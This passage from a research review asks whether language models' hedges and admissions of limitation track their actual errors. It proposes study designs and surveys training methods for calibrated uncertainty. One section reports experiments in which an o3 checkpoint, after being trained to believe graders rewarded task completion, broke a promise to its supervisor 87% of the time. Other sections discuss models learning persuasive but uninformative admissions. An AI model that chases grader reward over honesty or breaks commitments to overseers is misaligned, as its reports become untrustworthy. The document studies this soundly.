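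Part of the problem may be that even a model with a good estimate of its own accuracy can put that estimate into the wrong words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them describe each one with a phrase from a fixed list, such as "very likely" or "somewhat uncertain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but the phrases often ranked the predictions in a different order from the underlying numbers. The models were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than how likely the event was, and giving them the summary figures directly didn't solve the problem. Seven of the nine were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, but the group also included GPT-5.4.

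The newest closed models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and closed models released since may do better or worse. Neither experiment compared models' unprompted hedges with their actual errors.

### Humility as a formula

A model can learn to sound humble without any preference training. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese texts. They tested it on real historical events and on invented ones, such as an emperor ordering a general to conquer the Arab Empire. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, was 2.39 times as high for the invented events. So the model contained information that could have distinguished the real events from the invented ones.

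Its expressions of doubt didn't reflect this. Phrases such as "does not know" and "has not heard" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. This is probably because officials in the old texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident reply. The model copied this formula when a question resembled those in the texts, and otherwise confidently made up an answer.

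Chen and colleagues call this result "suggestive rather than definitive". The difference had a p-value of 0.023, but the test treated seven snapshots of a single training run as separate models. The model learned by imitating text and had no preference training. Chen and colleagues argue that models need explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, before they can say "I don't know" when they should. Their experiment shows at most that ordinary language modelling wasn't enough in this case. It didn't test whether preference training helps, and the evidence from reward models suggests that it can also hurt.

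### Do medical disclaimers follow error or topic?

Medical disclaimers fell steeply but unevenly between 2022 and 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, the starting figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average for 2024 was 7.5%, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers that year.

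The rate of disclaimers varied widely by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. Across all the models, the drug questions had the lowest rate of the five topics, at 2.5%, although a wrong answer about a drug interaction can do serious harm. The researchers didn't mark these answers as right or wrong, so the study can't show whether disclaimers appeared more often on the wrong ones.

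For medical images, the more accurate models added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that any one model adds disclaimers more often when it is wrong. It could also appear if newer models read images better and dropped their disclaimers for unrelated reasons. Within models, disclaimers were more common for images that showed serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added them to 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of the most suspicious ones.

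*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 908 answers to real patients' questions. All four models gave stronger warnings when the case was more urgent. The paper's scale for warnings runs from no disclaimer, through "I am not a doctor", to advice to seek help immediately, so the trend may mostly be in referrals. Warnings that get stronger with urgency are still useful, because people should check an answer more carefully when a mistake would do more harm, but they don't show how likely a mistake is.

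The most direct test is very small. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, described ten eye problems to each model five times and judged which answers could cause harm. They checked whether the problems with more potentially harmful answers also had more disclaimers.

| Problem | ChatGPT-4o: disclaimers | ChatGPT-4o: potentially harmful | DeepSeek R1: disclaimers | DeepSeek R1: potentially harmful |
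|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched cornea | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sudden double vision | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dry eye | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All ten problems | 41% | 50% | 58% | 38% |

For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no relationship between disclaimers and harmful answers (a correlation of about −0.07, calculated from the published figures). For ChatGPT-4o, problems with fewer disclaimers tended to have more harmful answers (about −0.51), the reverse of what should happen if disclaimers work as warnings. With only ten problems, both results are compatible with no relationship, or even a modest positive one. Knebel and colleagues therefore provide no evidence that disclaimers are more common where answers are more harmful, but they can't rule it out.

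Disclaimer rates vary so widely across other recent studies that it is hard to say how common disclaimers now are. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to every written question about low back pain and to none of the questions that included images. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays, while the study of declining disclaimers found none in the same model's answers about mammograms by November 2024. These gaps could come from differences in prompts, definitions and model versions, and they make a model's disclaimer rate in one setting a poor guide to its rate in another.

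These studies concern hedges, refusals or disclaimers. None tested whether models make more concessions when their conclusion is wrong. A model can make a concession and still sound completely certain of its conclusion, so it could do well on every test above even if its concessions were unrelated to its errors.

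## How could one measure whether an admission persuades or informs?

An admission informs users if it helps them accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones, and merely persuades them if it makes them accept more of both. Researchers have mostly studied separately how users respond to admissions, how reward models score them and whether they track error. These studies used different models and phrases, so their results can't show whether the same admission increases users' trust and receives a high reward but fails to track error. The four-step study proposed here could show this by combining methods that researchers have already used on related problems.

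1. Measure how well a model's unprompted admissions track its errors.
2. Show users the same answers with and without the admissions, and count separately how many right and wrong answers they accept.
3. Score the same pairs of answers with the reward model.
4. Compare versions of the model saved before and after preference training.

### Tracking within topics

The first step is to collect the model's ordinary answers to questions whose correct answers are known. The prompt shouldn't ask for hedges, because asking can change how well the hedges track error. Raters who don't know which answers are right mark hedges, disclaimers and concessions separately. A second group of raters, who know the correct answers, then judges whether each concession identifies the argument's real weakness.

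Researchers should calculate the AUROC within each topic as well as across all of them. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions, gets 90 right, and hedges 10% of its answers. It also answers 100 questions about drug interactions, gets 50 right, and hedges 50% of its answers. Within each topic, it hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Across both topics, it hedges 26 of its 60 wrong answers (43%) and 34 of its 140 right ones (24%), for an AUROC of about 0.60. Someone who asks about both topics can learn from the hedges that the model is worse at drug interactions, but someone who asks only about drug interactions can't use them to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

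Testing whether a model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones takes many questions. If it hedged 25% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones, roughly the rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, researchers would need about 115 of each in every topic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model is right 90% of the time on a topic, they would have to ask about 1,150 questions to get 115 wrong answers.

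### Randomising users to matched answers

In the second step, researchers randomly assign users to one of four versions of the same answers:

- no admissions
- the model's own admissions, where the model put them
- the same admissions, moved to answers chosen at random
- the same admissions, moved to wrong answers only

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the admissions as users would see them. The third shows how much of that effect remains when the admissions carry no information, and the fourth shows how much perfect placement would help. Researchers can move a general phrase such as "I'm not sure" from one answer to another, but a caveat about children's doses makes sense only in an answer about doses. They may therefore be able to use only the first two versions for narrow caveats and concessions.

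The puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* is a good template. The three versions that described the chosen piece differed in average length by only about two words, so length can't explain the effect of the hedges. But because the conversations were prerecorded, the experiment measured only what people said they would do. In the proposed study, users should act on the answers and earn money for good decisions.

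Each answer must also appear equally often with and without the admission. Otherwise, differences between the answers could be mistaken for an effect of the admission. A similar problem may have affected a study of Bad News, an online game that teaches people to recognise misinformation by having them spread it. In that study of 1,002 people in India, players became better at telling true headlines from false ones, by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone judged one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. The improvement was only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

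### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well users tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) and how ready they are to accept any answer (criterion). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of quality-control inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they see faults less clearly, so improving their eyesight would not solve the problem.

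Applied to a chatbot, the theory assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the user accepts the answer if that impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The user tends to accept answers when c is negative and to reject them when it is positive.

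If H is the share of right answers that users accept and F is the share of wrong answers they accept, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(25%) is −0.67. The table applies the formulas to an imaginary experiment.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
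|---|---|---|---|---|
| No admission | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Empty admission | 83% | 61% | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| Informative admission | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

The empty admission makes users more willing to accept every answer but no better at telling which ones are right. The informative admission doubles their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It also makes them more cautious overall, but they still accept as many right answers as before.

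Simpler measures would be less accurate. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that users accept falls from 25 to 22 percentage points with the empty admission, which looks like a slight loss of discernment. Counting good decisions, meaning right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected, could even make the empty admission look informative. If the model is right 70% of the time, users make good decisions 67.5% of the time without the admission and 69.8% with it. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the figure falls from 57.5% to 52.2%. The empty admission improves decisions whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time, because users then benefit from accepting more answers.

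A lower criterion is evidence of persuasion but not necessarily of harm. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of about 0.43, which means people were poor at recognising good advice, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were too reluctant to take any. An empty admission that won their trust would have improved their decisions on average, but it would also have left them more exposed to the AI's errors if it later got worse.

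The puzzle experiment shows why both measures are needed. With precise descriptions of the chosen pieces and no hedges, the average acceptance rates give a d' of 0.61 and a c of −0.49. Hedges on wrong moves raised d' to 0.98 and c to −0.14. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty raised c to −0.13 but gave a d' of only 0.25. The two kinds of hedge made people about equally cautious, but people were much better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the hedges were on wrong moves. The apparent fall in d' from 0.61 to 0.25 is uncertain because the underlying changes in acceptance were not statistically significant.

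Researchers can't calculate z for someone who accepts every right answer, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, and avoided this problem by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, a user who accepts all eight right answers has an acceptance rate of 8.5/9, or about 94%.

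The formulas also assume that users' impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. If they don't, a change in criterion can look like a change in sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that testing this assumption requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no choices. Users should also rate how likely each answer is to be right, perhaps on a six-point scale.

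Finally, researchers need an equivalence test to show that an admission left discernment unchanged, because a study that finds no significant change in d' may have been too small to detect one. They decide beforehand how large a change they would still regard as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used such tests to examine whether training against disinformation changed how people judged true and false statements.

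### Scoring the same pairs with the reward model

The third step is to test whether the reward model scores an answer higher with the admission than without it. The simplest test is a minimal edit, which adds or removes one phrase and changes nothing else. Fein and colleagues did this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers. The method works well for hedges and disclaimers, but less well for a concession that runs through a whole argument, because deleting it may leave a paragraph that no longer makes sense.

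Another language model can rewrite such an answer, but it may change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, corrected for this by rewriting twice. They tested the method on a feature that a reward model should ignore, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews, changing only the first letter.

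GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, which suggests that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Neither rewritten version had typos, so comparing them correctly showed no effect. Across the whole test, estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while estimates from two rewrites stayed near zero.

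For admissions, the method compares these scores:

- If the original answer contains the admission, remove it and then put it back. The effect is the score of the version with the admission put back, minus the score of the version without it.
- If the original answer lacks the admission, add it and then take it out again. The effect is the score of the version with the admission, minus the score of the version from which it has been taken out.

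Neither comparison uses the original answer's score. The average effect over many answers is correct if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unwanted change when it adds the feature as when it removes it, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

Admissions could easily break the first assumption. When a model adds a concession, it may also soften the conclusion, and when it removes one, it may leave the conclusion soft. Researchers should check by hand that the conclusion is equally firm in both versions. They also need to separate the effect of admitting a limitation from the effect of the information in the admission. "These figures are from adults" might score well because it tells the user something useful. Comparing it with an equally long factual sentence that admits nothing would help.

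Reading the answers is a poor substitute for these tests. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then tested each suggestion in two ways. If the suggestion is right, adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. For the three reward models studied, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed both tests. A researcher who notices a concession in a highly rated answer therefore shouldn't assume that the concession raised the rating.

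People should also choose between the two versions in each pair, as raters do in preference training. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs made by rewriting twice and reported two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the majority of people. Both are necessary, because if people and the reward model each preferred the admission in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both would have a skew of 50% while miscalibration would be 100%.

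The scores for right and wrong answers must stay separate, because both are needed to predict how training will change hedging. In the earlier example, the model hedges 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and the penalty strength τ is 0.1. If a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by 0.1 points and raises the score of a wrong one by 0.1, then at the theoretical optimum training would cut hedges to about 4% of right answers and raise them to about 54% of wrong ones. The fourth step can test such predictions.

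The scores must also come from the version of the reward model that developers used, because a reward model's sensitivity to style can apparently change as it learns. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made small edits to features such as formatting and tone to find training examples that might encourage a reward model to rely on superficial features, then gave those examples less weight. When they ran this test only once, before training, the final reward model scored 66.4 on a benchmark, worse than the 69.0 it scored with ordinary training. When they kept testing throughout training, it scored 73.1.

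### Comparing checkpoints before and after preference training

In the fourth step, researchers put the same questions to two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), one from just before preference training and one from just after it. They then repeat the first two steps with both sets of answers.

Preference training can change a model's answers as well as its admissions, so users might trust the later checkpoint more because it writes more clearly. Researchers should therefore show users both checkpoints' answers with and without the admissions. The effect of the admissions at each checkpoint is the difference in how users respond to the two versions, and researchers can compare this effect between checkpoints to see whether it changes with training. The checkpoints will also get different questions wrong, so it helps to analyze separately the questions on which both give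 the same answer.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates sensitivity (d') from criterion (c) to study when language models should act, and the same distinction applies to when they should hedge. Preference training can change how readily a model hedges (c) or how well it picks the answers to hedge (d'). Both changes affect the AUROC. In the earlier example, a uniform penalty cut hedges from 10% to 1.5% of right answers and from 30% to 5.5% of wrong ones, which would lower the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.52.

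Another useful measure is the odds ratio, the odds of a hedge on a wrong answer divided by the odds of a hedge on a right one. In this example it is about 3.9 both before and after the penalty. A change in the odds ratio would suggest that training had altered which answers the model hedges. But the odds ratio can't replace the AUROC, because it would also stay at 3.9 if a large bonus made the model hedge nearly every answer.

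Even a clear change wouldn't prove that a reward for admissions caused it, since preference training rewards many things at once. A stronger test would be to train two copies of the earlier checkpoint, one with the ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model corrected so that an admission doesn't itself raise or lower the score, perhaps by the method Fein and colleagues used for hedges. If empty admissions became common only in the first copy, the reward for them would be the likely cause.

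### Does a model admit limits because graders like it?

A model might admit limitations out of habit or because it has learned what graders reward, and the two can look the same from outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a test that could tell them apart. The paper defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model's output.

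The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, which described what the grader and users wanted but not how any model behaved. The measure is

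grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy uses it

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows the users. The graders' and users' preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that graders like a style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too. The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead of stating them in the prompt, because a model may treat such a prompt as a test.

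The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning the first version and 9% of the time after learning the second. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

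The researchers also tried the method on three models whose aims they knew, because they had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three aims correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it still identified the grader and leadership aims, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model.

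To adapt the design, researchers could write one set of documents in which graders reward admissions of limitation and users prefer plain answers, and another in which these preferences are reversed. They would train a copy of the model on each set, then ask both copies ordinary factual questions. Many more admissions from the first copy would be evidence that the model admits limits because it believes graders like it. Researchers should compare the copies with each other and not with the original model, since training on thousands of documents about admissions could affect how often either copy makes them. They should compare the odds of an admission as well as the percentages, as Højmark and colleagues do, because a rate that starts near zero has little room to fall.

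The gap needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers, because a model could make admissions to please graders and still place them accurately, for example if it believed that graders check the answers. If learning that graders like admissions made them more common on both, the added admissions wouldn't help users find the model's errors. A gap near zero wouldn't rule out persuasion, because the model may have failed to recall the documents while answering. A habit that training has rewarded can also be misleading even if the model has no beliefs about graders.

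The evidence from o3 shows that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. It doesn't show that any model admits limits for this reason. The evidence comes from a single training run aimed at improving capabilities, and most of the tests involved short programming tasks.

### What could mislead the study

*Effects on other answers.* An admission can affect how users judge answers that don't contain one, as warning labels on some headlines affected how people judged unlabelled ones. Suppose people who never see a hedge accept 50% of wrong answers. A second group sees hedges on half of the wrong answers and accepts 40% of those but 60% of the others. Comparing these two rates suggests that hedges prevent many mistakes, yet the second group also accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. The study therefore needs a group that sees no admissions. It should also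 end with several answers that are identical for everyone and contain no admissions, some in the same conversation and some in a new one. If the groups that saw earlier admissions accept more of these answers, the admissions have increased trust in later answers.

Users may stop noticing an admission they have read a hundred times, so a half-hour experiment can't show its effect after three months. A better study would bring people back over several weeks and check whether the effect shrinks. Researchers should also tell some participants afterwards which answers were right, because in experiments by Sah and colleagues, such feedback removed the effect of an adviser's confidence.

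In the experiment with the university database course, a disclaimer left students' reported trust in the tutor unchanged but may have made them less likely to follow its bad advice. The main measure should therefore be which answers users accept when a mistake costs them money. Users should give their own answer before they see the model's, so that cases where they already agreed don't count as acceptance. The study should also let users check an answer before deciding, since many will want to, and count how often they do.

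Experiments often make half of the answers wrong, which is convenient but may make people unusually suspicious. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game made people rate true items as more reliable when half of the items were true, but not when most were false. At least one group of participants should therefore see errors about as often as the model makes them in normal use.

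*Sample size.* O'Keefe and Hoeken's figure of 780 participants for detecting a correlation of r = 0.10 means about 390 in each of two groups. That correlation is equivalent to a difference (d) of about 0.20 standard deviations between the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 390 people

The four versions in the second step would therefore need about 1,560 people.

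This assumes that each person judges one answer. If each person judged eight, and the correlation between one person's judgements were 0.2, about 120 people per group would be enough. But the researchers would still need many different questions, because a result based on eight questions may not hold for others.

The most important comparison is between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Detecting a ten-point change in the gap between them takes about four times as many judgements as detecting a ten-point change in acceptance alone. Showing that d' has stayed the same also takes a lot of data. With 390 people per group, each judging eight right and eight wrong answers, the study could at best rule out changes in d' larger than about 0.14.

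### What each pattern of results would show

In the table, changes in d' and c are relative to users who saw the same answers without admissions. A lower c means users accepted answers more readily.

| Tracking within topics | Effect on users | Reward model and checkpoints | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | c falls, d' stays the same | The admission scores higher on right and wrong answers alike, and becomes more common after training | Strong support for the hypothesis: preference training has produced admissions that persuade without informing |
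| None | c falls, d' stays the same | The admission earns no extra reward, and is as common before training as after | The admissions persuade without informing, but they come from somewhere else, such as imitation of human writing |
| None | c rises, d' stays the same | The admission scores lower and becomes rarer | Evidence against the hypothesis: empty admissions make users distrust everything, and training removes them |
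| None | d' rises, and users check more answers | Any | The admission helps by prompting people to check, although it says nothing about which answers are wrong |
| None | No change in c or d' | Any | Users ignore the admission |
| Present | d' rises, whether or not c falls | The admission scores higher mainly on wrong answers, and the odds ratio rises | Preference training has made the admissions more informative, and any extra trust is at least partly deserved |
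| Present | d' stays the same | Any | The admissions contain information that users don't notice or can't use |
| Present before training, weaker after | d' rises less with the later checkpoint's admissions | The admission scores about the same on right and wrong answers | Training has made useful warnings less informative, either by changing where they appear or by making them very rare or very common |

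## How can models be trained to admit limits accurately?

Developers can make a model's admissions more accurate by scoring them against the facts. Several methods have worked, mostly on small models and questions with checkable answers, but the gains shrink on unfamiliar subjects. Most of these methods score a number, a refusal or a separate report, and leave the wording of ordinary answers largely unscored.

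### Why scoring only for accuracy discourages admissions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, guessing earns more points on average than answering "I don't know", however small the chance of being right. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

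"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details. Developers who want high scores on these tests therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

Accuracy-only scoring affects refusals more than hedges. If the grader accepts "probably Canberra" as right, that answer earns the same point as "Canberra", and "probably Sydney" earns the same zero as "Sydney". The scoring therefore neither encourages nor discourages hedging.

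Training can unpredictably strengthen or weaken habits that the score ignores. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already tended to admit when its solution to an arithmetic puzzle had failed. They trained it further in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten runs ended above the original model's rate and ten below. Even with the same random seed and data, changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affected rounding, moved the share between 19% and 85%.

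The same thing happened with an irrelevant phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, the phrase's frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. These were mostly small models, and some other model families didn't show such a large spread. But the results suggest that researchers who compare one model before and after preference training could mistake luck for an effect of the reward, so they should repeat the training several times.

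Feng and colleagues also reduced the spread in the admission rate by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles. The standard deviation fell from 0.19 to 0.09, although the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. The penalty preserves whatever habits the original model had, so it helps only if those were good.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Kalai and colleagues propose tests with an announced penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper lists two, but its formula gives three). The expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%.

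Telling already-trained models about a penalty for wrong answers did little to change their behaviour. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model with those rates would average about −9 points per question, while a model that never answered would score zero.

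Their alternative, Reinforced Hesitation, applies the penalty during training:

1. The prompt gives the model a problem and permits it to say "I don't know".
2. A checker compares the model's answer with the correct one.
3. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ.
4. Training makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

A model that maximises this reward answers only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10. The table shows the results for a four-billion-parameter model on hard school mathematics.

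| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model gave up one right answer for every five errors it avoided, and with a penalty of 10, about three right answers for every error. The higher penalty may be sensible for questions about drug doses, but it would irritate people using a homework helper. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

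Rewards also have no effect unless the model still sometimes says "I don't know." In experiments on code, Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding admissions could make them more common, but not once the model had stopped producing them during training.

### Paying for true confidence

Refusing to answer is a crude way to admit a limit, because a model that is 60% sure often has something useful to say. A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it states its true chance of being right. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated confidence, q, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

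Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it states 60%, its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If it states 90%, its expected penalty is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

If a model has probability p of being correct and states probability q, its expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the last term depends on what the model states, and it is zero when q equals p. The penalty is the same whether the model understates or overstates its confidence by a given amount. If p is 60%, for example, stating either 30% or 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.33.

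Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this rule in reinforcement learning. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence. It earns one point if the answer is right, and the Brier penalty is subtracted whether the answer is right or wrong. If its stated confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This reward rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

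Some other scoring rules would undermine accuracy. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it subtracts about 0.69 points when a model states 50% confidence in an answer that is 50% likely to be right. The expected reward is then 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could get a higher reward, zero, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

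| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The fall in calibration error to 0.03, which is close to perfect, does not by itself show that the model's confidence tracks which of its answers are right. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% for every answer would have no calibration error, yet its AUROC would be 0.5. Its Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for accuracy and 0.21 for the one Damani and colleagues trained. A model could therefore get most of that improvement just by not claiming near-certainty every time. The rise in AUROC to 0.69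 is better evidence that the model learned which of its answers to doubt.

The new reward reduced calibration error more than reasoning about uncertainty did. Asking the accuracy-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing this analysis from the model trained with the new reward raised its error only from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Matching hedges to consistency

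Other methods work on ordinary wording. Eikema and colleagues call theirs Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It teaches a model to hedge according to how consistently it gives an answer, and needs no correct answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each question from the model.
2. For each answer, estimate the model's confidence as the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. Choose a matching hedge, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% and "certain" above 90%.
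4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is likely."
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

Working hedges into the answers raised faithfulness, a measure of how well a model's wording matches its own uncertainty, from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Instructing the models to express uncertainty raised it only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The gains carried over to two other question sets. In tests of the largest model, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

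A model could score about 0.75 just by hedging every answer, but that is unlikely to explain the result here because the training examples vary their hedges with the model's confidence.

The method also teaches a model to call a wrong answer certain if it gives that answer every time. When confidence is low, the wording can be confusing. One trained model, asked who had directed the film Two of Us, replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley. Elsley was the model's own answer, but a reader could think the model was correcting someone else's.

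MetaFaith uses prompts instead of training. Liu and colleagues wrote a master prompt for getting one language model to write instructions for another. The instructions draw on human metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking, and tell the second model to reflect on its confidence and express its uncertainty in the answer. Across 14 models and ten question sets, the instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges chose the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. Anyone can use the method with a closed model, but it works only while the instructions are in place.

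### Grading a confession separately

All these methods give the admission and the answer to the same reader. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it to report on that answer. The report lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

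In ordinary preference training, "I could be wrong" can raise or lower an answer's score by changing how the whole answer looks to a rater. When the answer and the report are graded separately, the answer's grader ignores the report, so an admission there can't make the answer seem more candid or reduce its reward. The model therefore has no reason to use the report to make its answer look better.

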